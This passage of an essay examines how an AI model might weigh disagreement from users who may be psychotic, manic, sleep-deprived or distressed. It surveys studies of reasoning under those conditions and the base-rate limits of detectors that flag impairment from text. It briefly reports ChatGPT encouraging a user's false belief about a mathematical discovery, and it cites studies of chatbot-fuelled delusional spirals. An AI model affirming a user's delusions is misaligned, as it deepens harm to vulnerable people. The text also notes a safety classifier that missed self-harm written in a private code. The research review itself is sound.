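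Hardly anyone who is well says in earnest that presenters read their thoughts, so the claim raises the probability of psychosis from 1 per cent to 98. A claim about an intruder is different because burglars, former partners and landlords with spare keys do get into people's homes. In the last row, 240 of the 300 other users are assumed to be right, as are 5 of the 100 psychotic ones, since people with psychosis can have intruders too. This claim should still make an assistant much more suspicious, because it raises the probability of psychosis from 1 per cent to 25. But three out of four people who make it are not psychotic, and most of those who make it are telling the truth.

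Stalking, poisoning and surveillance are also common themes of delusions, but they do happen, and real victims have an unusually strong reason to talk about them. An assistant therefore has to compare how often ill people make such a claim with how often other people do, including those for whom it is true. It isn't enough to know that the claim is rare or that ill people often make it.

The zero in the table is still slightly circular, because the assistant bases it on the same knowledge of television that it is using against Ruth. This problem doesn't arise with people who claim to be the messiah, because there is supposed to be only one. Even if one claimant were genuine, all the others would be wrong, so you can distrust claimants in general without having judged any of them. But if presenters really could read thoughts, a great many of the people who say so might be right. The assistant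 can avoid the circularity by relying on what else is true of people who hold the belief. If they often also have disorganised speech, and often give up the belief when they recover, the assistant can conclude that the belief is a sign of psychosis without assuming anything about presenters.

The assistant was already nearly certain that presenters can't read thoughts, so this inference matters more for Ruth's other claims. Her belief about presenters is some reason for the assistant to give less weight to her report about the neighbour. Independence allows this, because the assistant's view about television isn't part of its reasoning about the flat. How much less depends on whether the illness affects that kind of judgment.

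Repeated disagreement can also be stronger evidence than a single disagreement. Christensen imagines that 99 per cent of almanacs are right 98 per cent of the time, and the rest only 1 per cent of the time. You have very good reason to think that yours is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it once, you should become much less sure of what yours says. If the stranger's contradicts it on 17 facts in a row, you should conclude that the stranger's is a bad one, and go back to trusting yours even about the first fact. Fewer disagreements would be enough for yes-or-no questions. If good almanacs make their mistakes independently, the chance that the stranger's is a bad one rises from 1 per cent to 20 per cent after one disagreement, 86 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three.

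Ruth has disputed exactly three things, but this is weaker evidence against her than the example suggests, because the example assumes that you look up facts at random. People talking to an assistant bring up whatever they object to and pass over the dozens of statements they accept. Ruth's disputes may also be connected, if fear about the flat is making her anxious about the rent. And the argument works only for someone who already has good reason to think their own almanac is sound.

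### Martha Mitchell

In June 1972 police arrested five burglars at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. Martha Mitchell was in California. Her husband John had been President Nixon's attorney general and was running his re-election campaign. A few days later she phoned Helen Thomas, a reporter for United Press International, and the call broke off. Mitchell afterwards said that a security man had torn the phone from the wall and kept her prisoner in her hotel, and that a doctor had sedated her by force. She also said that the White House was involved in illegal activity. Nixon's aides told journalists that she drank and was unstable.

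On New Year's Day 1975 a jury convicted John Mitchell of conspiracy, obstruction of justice and perjury. That February the *New York Times* ran a story headed *McCord Declares That Mrs. Mitchell Was Forcibly Held*. James McCord was one of the burglars and had run security for the campaign, so he was in a position to know.

The psychologist Brendan Maher later named a clinical error after her. In the Martha Mitchell effect, a clinician hears an improbable but true story, doesn't check it, and diagnoses a delusion. Asking what you would expect if she were right would have worked better. If her husband's staff had locked her up and drugged her, she would sound frantic and say that powerful men were conspiring to silence her. Her story was true, even though by many accounts she did drink heavily.

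Mitchell's case can't show how often clinicians make this mistake, and people remember it because it turned out so dramatically. But it does show why the mistake is hard to correct. Once listeners had attributed her account to drink or illness, they had little reason to look for evidence supporting it. An assistant is less able to check than a clinician, who can at least telephone the family, although in Mitchell's case that would have meant asking her husband, who was himself involved in Watergate.

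### Claims that stop being impossible

How strongly a claim suggests illness depends partly on what the world is like, which can change. In 1985, a doctor would have worried about a patient who said the telephone in her pocket kept a record of everywhere she went, but ordinary phones now do this.

Claims about what AI can do may go out of date even faster. In August 2025 the *New York Times* described a Canadian recruiter who spent three weeks convinced, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. After stories like his, claiming to have made a great mathematical discovery with a chatbot became one of the standard signs of a delusion. This was a sensible rule of thumb, because no chatbot at the time could settle a famous open problem, so a user who said one had was almost certainly wrong.

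But a rule like that is reliable only as long as the limitation it is based on remains. Once AI systems can settle famous problems, a user who says that an AI has settled one, or that they settled one with an AI's help, may be right.

A layman who claimed to have such a proof would still probably be mistaken, because he is much less likely than a professional mathematician to succeed or to notice a flaw in the proof. But the claim would be much weaker evidence that he was ill. It is also easier to test than most claims. If he has a version of the proof that a computer can check, nobody needs to estimate how reliable he or the assistant is.

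An assistant is especially likely to get this wrong, because unless it looks things up, its idea of what is impossible dates from its training. If it was trained before a famous proof came out, it could mistake a user who had read about the proof in the news for someone deluded. Christensen notes that you can't attribute a disagreement to drunkenness or breakdown when many people are on the other side, because it would be ridiculous to suppose that all of them were drunk. An assistant usually can't apply this reasoning, because it sees only one conversation at a time. Thousands of users might be telling it about the same proof, but each would seem to be the only one who believed it.

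### Doubting your own reasons first

Some defenders of modesty about one's opinions suggest that when someone you had taken for a peer disagrees with you, you should become less sure of your reasons before you think less of the person. Otherwise, they argue, a crank who has convinced himself that there are no more real numbers than whole numbers, and whom every mathematician disagrees with, could save his theory by concluding that mathematicians are fools.

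Critics reply that if you learn someone got an obvious question wrong last week, you can reasonably trust her less on a new question today, so it seems odd that you can't trust her less on the question she is getting wrong now. The best answer is that when a truth really is obvious, nearly everyone else accepts it too, and their agreement is evidence against her that is independent of your own opinion. The assistant has this kind of evidence against Ruth's claim that presenters can read thoughts, which almost everyone rejects, but not against her claim that her neighbour has been in her flat, because nobody else has an opinion on that.

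The rule is also worth having because people are poor judges of who their peers are. King (2012), in *Disagreement: What's the Problem?*, argues that real peers are rare, since two people hardly ever have exactly the same evidence on a complicated question. He doesn't think this justifies dismissing disagreement, because it is often unclear which of two people is better placed, and the less clear it is, the more doubtful both of their opinions become. Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, adds that even if you did meet a peer, you shouldn't be confident that you had recognised one. Betts draws on psychological research into general biases, not on experiments in which people rated their opponents in an argument, so the paper doesn't show how large the errors are. One relevant bias is the horns effect, in which a single bad impression of a person spoils your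 opinion of everything else about them. Betts also stresses that people can't detect such biases by introspection.

Ruth's remark about television could easily have this effect. The assistant had doubted her story about the neighbour only because such intrusions are uncommon, which was a weak reason. After the remark, it may become much more confident that nobody has been in the flat, although it has learned nothing about the lock, the keys or the neighbour.

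## How far do psychosis, mania and acute distress impair reasoning?

Ruth's remark about television should make the assistant trust her less about her flat and her rent only if whatever caused the remark also affects her judgment of those things. Psychologists have studied whether impairment spreads in this way much more thoroughly for psychosis than for mania or acute distress. They usually compare patients with healthy people on an artificial task, which shows whether the patients think differently on average but doesn't directly show how often someone in that state is right about something like her own front door.

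### The beads task

An experimenter shows you two jars of beads, one with 85 red and 15 blue, the other with 15 red and 85 blue. She hides both jars and says she will draw beads from one of them, but she actually shows you beads one at a time in an order she fixed in advance. After each bead, you can name the jar or ask for another bead. Researchers count how many beads you ask for, and if you decide after only one or two, they call it jumping to conclusions.

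*Psychosis, Delusions and the "Jumping to Conclusions" Reasoning Bias* (Dudley, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) pooled 33 studies that compared people with psychosis with healthy people, 1,935 in all, on a task in which people see beads drawn from one of two jars and decide which jar they come from. The people with psychosis decided about 1.4 beads sooner, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations, which would be about 8 points on the scale of an IQ test. In the studies that counted extreme cases, 48 per cent of people with psychosis decided after one or two beads, but so did 29 per cent of healthy people. The figure for people with other mental health problems was 28 per cent, though it comes from only 103 patients.

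Deciding early isn't necessarily a mistake. If the first two beads are both red, there is already a 97 per cent chance that they came from the mostly red jar, yet the researchers would class someone who stops there as hasty. The task measures how much evidence people want before they decide, which is only loosely connected to their reliability.

Some researchers suspect that patients do badly because they misunderstand the instructions. The pooled results count against this as a full explanation, since the gap between patients and healthy people was larger in studies that gave people practice or several trials. But very few studies kept the tester from knowing who was a patient. *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* (2023) adds that researchers often don't report the test conditions or don't match them for both groups. A patient tested on a ward before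 lunch, for example, may hurry for reasons unrelated to psychosis.

General intelligence is a more serious rival explanation. *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability* (Tripoli, Quattrone and colleagues, 2021) compared 817 people in their first episode of psychosis with 1,294 people from the same areas. It used a harder version of the beads task, with 60 beads of one colour and 40 of the other. The first two beads were blue and then red, so anyone who decided after two was guessing. Patients asked for 1.4 fewer beads and scored almost 17 points lower on a short IQ test. Adjusting for IQ reduced the difference in beads to 0.3, which was no longer statistically significant. IQ accounted for an estimated 79 per cent of the original difference.

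This doesn't show that the patients reasoned normally, because psychosis may lower IQ scores. But it affects which mistakes an assistant should expect. If patients are hasty because their thinking is generally weaker, they should also make more mistakes with sums and dates, but if haste is part of what produces delusions, it might affect little else.

Researchers disagree about how closely jumping to conclusions is linked to delusions. In *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions*, Mclean, Mattiske and Balzan (2017) found that people with schizophrenia who had delusions at the time jumped to conclusions more than those who didn't, and that those without delusions did so no more than healthy people. This suggests that the problem comes and goes with the delusions. But Tripoli and colleagues found no such link among their patients, and *Jumping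 to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025), which pooled 42 studies with 7,604 participants, found no meaningful relationship between jumping to conclusions and the number of delusion-like ideas people had. In *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders*, 53 per cent of 300 patients jumped to conclusions, compared with 41 per cent of 51 healthy people. The difference wasn't significant, but with so few healthy people the researchers could easily have missed a real one.

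The tendency to jump to conclusions can also change quickly. In *A Randomized Experimental Investigation of Reasoning Training for People With Delusions*, patients who had a single training session gathered more evidence before reaching a conclusion. A few also became less sure of their delusions, but too few to rule out chance.

### Evidence against a belief

A person can gather plenty of evidence and still ignore whatever contradicts her belief, a tendency psychologists call the bias against disconfirmatory evidence. In one test, participants see a picture of a mermaid one fragment at a time. The early fragments could equally well belong to a fish or a seal. After each fragment, participants rate how plausible several interpretations are, and the researchers measure how far the rating for "fish" drops once the picture clearly shows something else.

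Kaliuzhna, Chambon and colleagues (2012) report in *Belief Revision and Delusions* that Moritz and Woodward gave this test to people with schizophrenia. The patients lowered their ratings of the wrong answers less than other people did, but accepted the correct answer, the mermaid, just as readily. Kaliuzhna and colleagues suggest that some patients may have stopped attending to the wrong answers because they had up to nine interpretations to rate each time.

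Mclean and colleagues found that this bias, too, was stronger in people with current delusions, but they had only eight studies to pool. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics* (Samson, Livet and colleagues, 2024) graded the evidence for this bias between poor and poor-to-moderate, mainly because the samples were small and the estimates imprecise.

In *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, Halverson, Kittleson and colleagues (2026) tested 75 people who had recently been in hospital with acute psychosis and 70 people without a psychotic disorder. Being a patient explained about 7 per cent of the variation in how well people used new evidence, compared with 24 per cent of the variation in working memory and 29 per cent in learning a list of words. The comparison group had three more years of education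 on average, which may account for some of these differences. Patients who updated their beliefs poorly held their delusions with more conviction, although this link was only marginal after the researchers corrected for running several tests. Among patients, general cognitive ability had no clear link with how severe their delusions were.

People's inflexibility is much easier to see when they reason about a delusion. In *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions*, Ward and Garety (2019) report that about half of people with delusions say no when interviewers ask whether they could possibly be mistaken, and only about a quarter can think of another explanation for their experiences. This is partly true by definition, but it still means that a user who repeats a delusional claim gives the assistant almost no new evidence for it.

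### Is reasoning outside the delusion spared?

Formal logic is a fairly clean test of reasoning, because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's view of the world. For example, the argument "all birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though it is false. Healthy people often misjudge such arguments because their common sense interferes.

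Owen, Cutting and David (2007), in *Are people with schizophrenia more logical than healthy volunteers?*, compared groups with similar IQs and found, as they had predicted, that people with schizophrenia did better than healthy people when logic and common sense conflicted. The study was small, though, and the result hasn't held up well. In *Exploring logical reasoning abilities in schizophrenia patients*, 25 patients did worse than 26 healthy people. Other researchers later gave 29 arguments to 38 newly admitted patients and 38 healthy people. The healthy group did somewhat better, but the differences were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for intelligence and other test scores.

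Poor scores in this kind of study can result from medication, low motivation, disruption from active symptoms or samples that mix very different patients, according to *Logical reasoning*. Findings on a related skill, working out what would have happened if events had gone differently, are also inconsistent. *Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases* cites two studies that found people with schizophrenia impaired at such inferences and two larger ones that found their overall ability intact.

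On balance, people with schizophrenia seem to be about as good at following an argument as others of similar intelligence. When a deluded person reaches a strange conclusion, the error is more likely to be in a premise than in the reasoning from it. For example, someone who believed that television presenters could read her thoughts would be acting logically if she covered the television.

Kaliuzhna and colleagues ran the experiment most similar to a user disagreeing with an assistant. They asked 30 people with schizophrenia, all but two of whom had at least mild delusions, and 30 healthy people to say when 35 events happened, such as the death of Marilyn Monroe. Participants then saw another person's answers and could change their own.

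The patients' first answers were off by 30.4 years on average, and the healthy group's by 28.2. After the advice, the average errors fell to 16.4 and 15.8 years. Patients were no more confident in their first answers than the healthy group, and they gave other people's advice more weight. The patients were stable and on medication, and groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest difference. Still, someone who won't reconsider her delusion may be entirely open to correction about the date of an election.

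That openness may have limits. *Neural correlates of uncertainty processing in psychosis spectrum disorder* (2025) found that 19 patients updated their beliefs as quickly overall as 40 healthy people in a task where participants predicted an outcome that sometimes changed suddenly. But after a prediction had gone badly wrong, when changing a belief matters most, the patients tended to stick to theirs.

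People with psychosis can often still reason logically about subjects outside their delusions, but their memory and general mental performance are weaker on average. An assistant therefore has some reason to double-check a psychotic user's arithmetic, but no good reason to assume she can't be reasoned with on any subject.

### Mania

Researchers know less about reasoning during mania, partly because acutely manic people are hard to test. Those who agree to sit through an hour of tasks are probably less ill than those who don't.

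*Decision-making cognition in mania and depression* (Murphy, Rubinsztein and colleagues, 2001) reports the results of a gambling game. A computer shows ten boxes, some red and some blue, with a token hidden in one. You guess the colour of the box that hides the token, then bet points on your guess. With seven red boxes and three blue, you should pick red. The 18 manic patients picked the less likely colour more often than healthy people did, and the more severe their mania, the worse they chose. Depressed patients didn't have this problem, although both groups were slow to decide.

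Part of the difference persists between episodes. *Iowa Gambling Task performance in euthymic bipolar I disorder* (Edge, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies that used a card game in which some decks lose money over time. People with bipolar disorder whose mood was normal at the time made riskier choices than other people by about 0.35 standard deviations. They also learn word lists less well when their mood is normal, and worse still during mania, according to *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Neurocognitive Deficits in Bipolar Illness* (Kurtz and Gerraty, 2009).

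Overconfidence is harder to measure fairly. Clinicians diagnose mania partly by an inflated opinion of oneself, so we learn little from finding it in manic patients. Stern and Berrenberg (1979) instead studied students with manic traits, in *Skill-set, success outcome, and mania as determinants of the illusion of control*. After being told they had done well at guessing coin tosses, these students expected more success on later tosses than other students did. If the same is true of patients, an assistant that praises a manic user's first idea may make her surer of the next one.

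People in a manic episode are also poor judges of whether they are ill. *Insight in Bipolar Disorder*, a review by Látalová (2012), found that patients recognise their illness less well during mania than in remission. A user's claim that she has never thought more clearly is therefore very weak evidence that she is well. It isn't evidence that she is manic either, because many well people feel this way on a good day.

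### Lost sleep

Lack of sleep is a symptom of mania and a possible trigger for it, but it also impairs people with no mental disorder. The type of impairment matters a lot for Ruth. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) pooled 70 articles on people who had been awake for up to two days. Lapses of attention increased by almost 0.8 standard deviations. Accuracy on reasoning problems fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. A tired person who concentrates on a problem may still solve it, but she is likely to miss a line or forget a figure.

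After a second night without sleep, people can develop symptoms of psychosis. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis With Increasing Time Awake* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 21 studies of people kept awake for long periods. Visual distortions, anxiety and irritability began within one or two days. By the third day, people were having hallucinations involving several senses, and some developed delusions. Most people's symptoms went away once they slept.

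Milder sleep loss can also make people suspicious. In *Disrupting Sleep*, Reeve, Emsley and colleagues (2018) limited 68 healthy volunteers to four hours' sleep for three nights and also tested them after normal sleep. The volunteers were more paranoid and had more hallucination-like experiences after the short nights. These changes were associated with worse mood, and the researchers found no sign that weaker working memory was responsible. A person short of sleep might therefore misjudge a neighbour's intentions even if she can still remember a string of numbers.

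People don't notice how much sleep loss affects them. Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, restricted healthy adults to four or six hours of sleep a night for two weeks. The participants' performance kept getting worse, but after the first few days they felt only slightly sleepier.

### Acute distress and low mood

Experimenters can't put volunteers through a bereavement, so most use milder stress, such as having them make a speech to unfriendly judges or hold a hand in ice water before testing them. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) pooled 51 such studies in *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions*. Stress reduced working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations and flexible thinking, such as switching between rules, by about 0.3. Stressed people also became worse at ignoring distractions, but slightly better at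 stopping themselves from making a physical response.

These effects are small. A randomly chosen stressed person would have worse working memory than a randomly chosen unstressed person about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Panic or fresh grief may well impair working memory more than ice water does. Long-term anxiety has a similar effect. Moran (2016) pooled 177 samples in *Anxiety and Working Memory Capacity* and found that more anxious people scored about a third of a standard deviation lower.

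Distress also seems to differ in kind from delusion. According to *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions*, people who hold delusions with high conviction tend to jump to conclusions, but people who are just as convinced of their anxious beliefs do not. Changing patients' anxiety didn't seem to affect how hastily they reached conclusions. A frightened user may hold fewer facts in mind at once, so she could need shorter messages, but her fear gives an assistant little reason to think she won't respond to evidence.

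Some psychologists have even argued that low mood makes people more accurate. In *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students*, Alloy and Abramson (1979) had students press a button, or not press it, and watch whether a green light came on. The students then estimated how much control they had over the light. Non-depressed students sometimes thought they had control when they had none, and depressed students judged their control more accurately. This finding became known as depressive realism.

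The effect has mostly disappeared under further testing. *Depressive Realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012) pooled 75 studies and found a tiny advantage for depressed people, of 0.07 standard deviations. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) repeated the original experiment with about 380 people. Among adults recruited online, the more depressed people overestimated their control, the opposite of the original finding. Among students, depression made little difference. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat a sad user as especially clear-sighted. But the small pooled effect also counts against the assumption that low mood generally distorts judgment.

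### Decision-making capacity in hospital

Clinicians have also measured judgment more directly, by assessing whether psychiatric inpatients can make decisions about their own treatment. Many use the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, an interview of about 20 minutes. The interviewer explains the patient's diagnosis and proposed treatment, then rates how well the patient understands the information, sees that it applies to them, compares the options and states a choice. The tool has no pass mark, so a clinician still has to decide whether the patient has capacity, which the law defines separately for each decision.

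Estimates of how many psychiatric inpatients lack mental capacity vary widely. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients* (Okai, Owen and colleagues, 2007) found a median of 29 per cent. *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity in medical and psychiatric settings* (Lepping, Stanly and Turner, 2015) found an average of 45 per cent in psychiatric settings, and 34 per cent in general medical settings. Knowing only which type of ward a patient is on therefore helps only slightly in guessing whether they have capacity.

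The degree of impairment depends heavily on how ill the patients are. In *Mental capacity to make decisions on treatment in people admitted to psychiatric hospitals* (2008), Gareth Owen and colleagues assessed 200 people newly admitted to psychiatric hospital and found that 60 per cent lacked the capacity to make decisions about their treatment. The figure was 86 per cent among people detained under the Mental Health Act and 39 per cent among the rest. In *Regaining mental capacity for treatment decisions following psychiatric admission* (2011), the same group reported that just over a third of those who had lacked capacity regained it within a month of treatment.

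Capacity also depends on the decision. In *Unwell in hospital but not incapable*, Spencer, Gergel and colleagues (2018) assessed 84 inpatients with schizophrenia and related psychoses. About half had the capacity to decide whether to join a research project, but fewer than a third could decide about their own treatment. Deciding about treatment requires a patient to accept that he is ill, which psychosis often prevents. An assessment of whether a patient can decide about medication is therefore limited evidence of whether he can decide about joining research, and would be weaker evidence still of whether he can read a tenancy agreement.

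### What follows for Ruth

The table shows how much the groups overlap. The last column gives the share of affected people who would do better than the average unaffected person, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Condition and task | Average difference, in standard deviations | Affected people who beat the unaffected average |
|---|---|---|
| First-episode psychosis, short IQ test | 1.1 | 13% |
| Up to two days awake, lapses of attention | 0.8 | 21% |
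| Psychosis, beads drawn before deciding | 0.5 | 30% |
| Bipolar disorder between episodes, risky card choices | 0.35 | 36% |
| Acute stress, flexible thinking | 0.3 | 38% |
| Acute stress, working memory | 0.2 | 42% |
| Up to two days awake, accuracy of reasoning | 0.1 | 46% |

These figures show which kinds of mistake an assistant should expect. But the assistant can't use any of them directly as Ruth's reliability in the odds formula, because they are averages over people and a person's own state may change within hours.

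After three nights without sleep, Ruth is more likely to leave a figure out of her rent calculation or forget a payment than to misunderstand subtraction. The assistant should therefore lay out the sum line by line and ask whether anything is missing.

Her report about the neighbour is harder to assess, because people may hear things that aren't there and become suspicious by their third night without sleep. The assistant should give less weight to the footsteps she heard at four this morning than to the scratched lock she photographed last week, before she stopped sleeping. If her fear of the neighbour is part of the same delusion as her belief about presenters, her conviction is very weak evidence. But the studies of haste and of disconfirming evidence don't justify assuming that it is, because the effects are too small and too many healthy people reason the same way.

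The evidence most strongly supports discounting what Ruth says about the presenters, because people are least flexible when reasoning about a delusion. But lack of sleep alone may have caused the belief, in which case she might doubt it herself after a night or two of rest. The assistant would be wrong to conclude that she has a lasting illness.

The other user, Owen, argues about PSA tests in capitals, and his anger may mean he is under some stress. Even if he is, an average loss of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations on a laboratory task is far too small to justify no longer treating him as a peer on a question that divides doctors.

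## How well can an assistant recognise impairment from text?

An assistant can use this evidence only if it can tell which users are psychotic or manic, and very few users show signs of either. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) calculate that this is roughly 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported, and note that nobody outside the company has validated the figures.

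The estimate counts users whose messages show signs of psychosis or mania, not all users who are ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300. Someone in the middle of an episode may ask ChatGPT only for a recipe, and OpenAI's system presumably misses some people who do show signs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Vulnerability covers much more than psychosis or mania, so the two estimates don't conflict.

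OpenAI warns in a footnote that its system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. The company compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### How often a flag would be right

Suppose that 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users, 700 show signs, and the detector flags 630 of them. It also flags about 9,990 of the 999,300 who don't. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who do show signs, is only about 6 per cent.

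Suppose a flagged user disagrees with the assistant, which was 90 per cent confident of its answer. Without the flag, the assistant would have treated her as a peer who is right nine times in ten, and her disagreement would have lowered its confidence to 0.50. Even on the harsh assumption that anyone the detector flags correctly is just guessing, the flag raises that figure to only about 0.56, by the odds formula for uncertain impairment.

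| Other users wrongly flagged | Flags that are right | Assistant's confidence after a flagged user disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.56 |
| 0.1% | 39% | 0.75 |
| 0.01% | 86% | 0.88 |

These error rates are illustrative, but they show that false alarms affect the reliability of flags far more than missed cases do. Even if the detector in the top row caught every case, fewer than 7 per cent of its flags would be correct.

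Flags on single messages are even less reliable. If 0.01 per cent of messages show signs of impairment and a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, fewer than one in 100 of its flags will be correct.

Across 800 million people, the same 1 per cent error rate would mean about eight million false flags a week. If the errors were random from week to week, Owen would have a 41 per cent chance of at least one false flag in a year. But the errors probably wouldn't be random. A detector that reacts to capital letters would repeatedly flag Owen but not calmer writers.

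### Strong signs in a single conversation

An assistant that has read the whole conversation may have much better evidence than a detector's flag. A detector that catches 90 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other users is 90 times as likely to flag someone with signs as someone without. Ruth's remark that television presenters read her thoughts is much stronger evidence, because on the invented figures used earlier, a psychotic user is almost 5,000 times as likely as anyone else to say this.

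Those figures started from a 1 per cent chance of psychosis. If the assistant starts from 0.07 per cent instead, the remark still raises the probability to about 78 per cent, but Ruth's claim that someone has been coming into her flat raises it to only about 2 per cent, rather than 25. So a low starting point makes little practical difference when the sign is very strong, but it nearly cancels the effect of a weaker one.

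The assistant shouldn't treat a flag and its own reading of the conversation as separate evidence. If the detector flagged Ruth because she mentioned presenters, the flag adds nothing to what the assistant already knew. The assistant would learn more by asking her how she has been sleeping.

### Tests on samples full of cases

Most published tests use samples in which a large share of the people or messages show the condition, which makes flags look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use.

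Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter made by Verily, the health technology company where most of them work. Language models had written the 1,800 test messages, half of which described a crisis such as psychosis, self-harm or abuse. The filter caught 99 per cent of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged less than 1 per cent of the others. But the non-crisis messages were about things like appointments and insurance bills, and nine in ten of the crisis messages stated the danger outright.

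On 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from another dataset, the filter wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the harmless ones. Nelson and colleagues calculate that if 2 per cent of messages described a crisis, about 72 per cent of the filter's flags would be right, but they use the error rate from the easier test. With the 14 per cent rate from this harder test, only about 12 per cent of the flags would be right.

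The comparison with other filters illustrates the trade-off OpenAI describes. OpenAI's general moderation filter wrongly flagged only one of Verily's 900 ordinary messages but missed 523 of the 900 crisis messages.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 93 per cent for a classifier of delusion-related Reddit posts. Half of the posts came from forums related to delusions, and the study took the kind of forum as each post's correct label. Two people who labelled 100 of the posts by hand agreed with the forum labels only 80 per cent of the time. The classifier may have learned to recognise the usual topics of those forums rather than delusional belief.

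Psychiatric interviews give a model better material because the interviewer asks about symptoms directly. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) found that models' ratings of interview transcripts came close to human reliability, even in languages other than English. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models transcripts from 373 people, more than three-quarters of whom were at high risk of psychosis. The most accurate model recognised 93 per cent of the interviews that met the criteria for high risk, but also flagged 42 per cent of those that didn't. Nobody in the study had ever had a psychotic disorder, so the signs were fairly subtle.

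Older methods measure features of speech, such as how closely one phrase relates to the next. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes one that correctly identified 86 per cent of people with schizophrenia and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of others. At those rates, if 0.07 per cent of people had the condition, only about one flag in 270 would be correct. *Cross-linguistic benchmarking of NLP metrics for psychosis research* tested 51 measures of this kind on German and Russian speakers, and few did better than measuring how much a person said.

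### Tests on real conversations

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Beyond Simulations*. They used a language model to look for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 600 conversations, chosen at random from 20,000 that people had had with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Clinicians who didn't know the model's verdicts found these signs in six conversations. The model flagged those six and five others. The five false alarms made up less than 1 per cent of the harmless conversations but almost half of the model's flags.

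Six real cases are too few to show what share the detector would usually catch, and the true share could be as low as 54 per cent. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. The study didn't cover psychosis or mania. If a detector had the same error rates for a condition that affected 0.07 per cent of users, about 8 per cent of its flags would be correct, which is close to the figure in the top row of the table.

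Delusions are harder to judge than explicit talk of suicide. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. In a sample checked by hand, the model's labels matched those of most human raters 78 per cent of the time. The model did worse on violent thoughts. Two of the researchers read all 133 messages it had flagged and confirmed only 82.

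All 19 logs contained evidence of delusions, but only 15.5 per cent of the users' messages did. An assistant that sees a short stretch of such a conversation could easily see no sign of them.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used a similar method to look for user messages that endorsed a delusion. The method found 80 per cent of them, but a third of the messages it flagged did not endorse one. Such messages are much rarer among ordinary users, so a much larger share of the flagged messages would be false positives.

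Detectors also miss people who don't speak plainly. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), four models recognised an average of 37 per cent of explicit crisis statements, such as "I want to die", but only 14 per cent of indirect ones, such as a remark about stockpiling pills. Newer models may well do better, but one user of the chatbot Ash referred to self-harm and suicidal thoughts in a private code of shapes and colours, and its safety classifier didn't react to messages that used only the code. A person who has learned that mentioning the presenters worries people may be just as guarded.

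Whether an assistant flags someone can also depend on which model it runs on. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared how three models judged 3,000 items for signs of a crisis. All three agreed on 93 per cent of the items, but one model flagged 16 per cent and another 11 per cent.

### How well experts agree

Researchers score detectors against human judgment, which is unreliable when the question is whether a belief is delusional. In *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (Chen, Tauscher and colleagues, 2026), two clinical psychologists read transcripts of 136 audio diaries. They agreed on whether a delusion was present only 62 per cent of the time, and a third person settled their disagreements.

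Three language models, deciding by majority vote, had an F1 score of 0.87 against the final labels. F1 combines the share of delusions found with the share of flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. But everyone who recorded a diary had at least moderate persecutory thoughts, so the result is weak evidence of how often the models would flag delusions in an ordinary person's diary.

When the models had only a list of the types of delusion, between 40 and 48 per cent of the types they assigned were wrong. Adding definitions, exclusion rules and examples reduced this to between 25 and 33 per cent. An assistant in a conversation about rent is unlikely to have such detailed clinical guidance.

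OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. That figure doesn't measure how often clinicians would agree on a diagnosis. Two psychiatrists could agree that a user is manic but disagree about whether the reply was too blunt, or they could both approve of a reply but disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with the user.

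### What a clinician has that an assistant lacks

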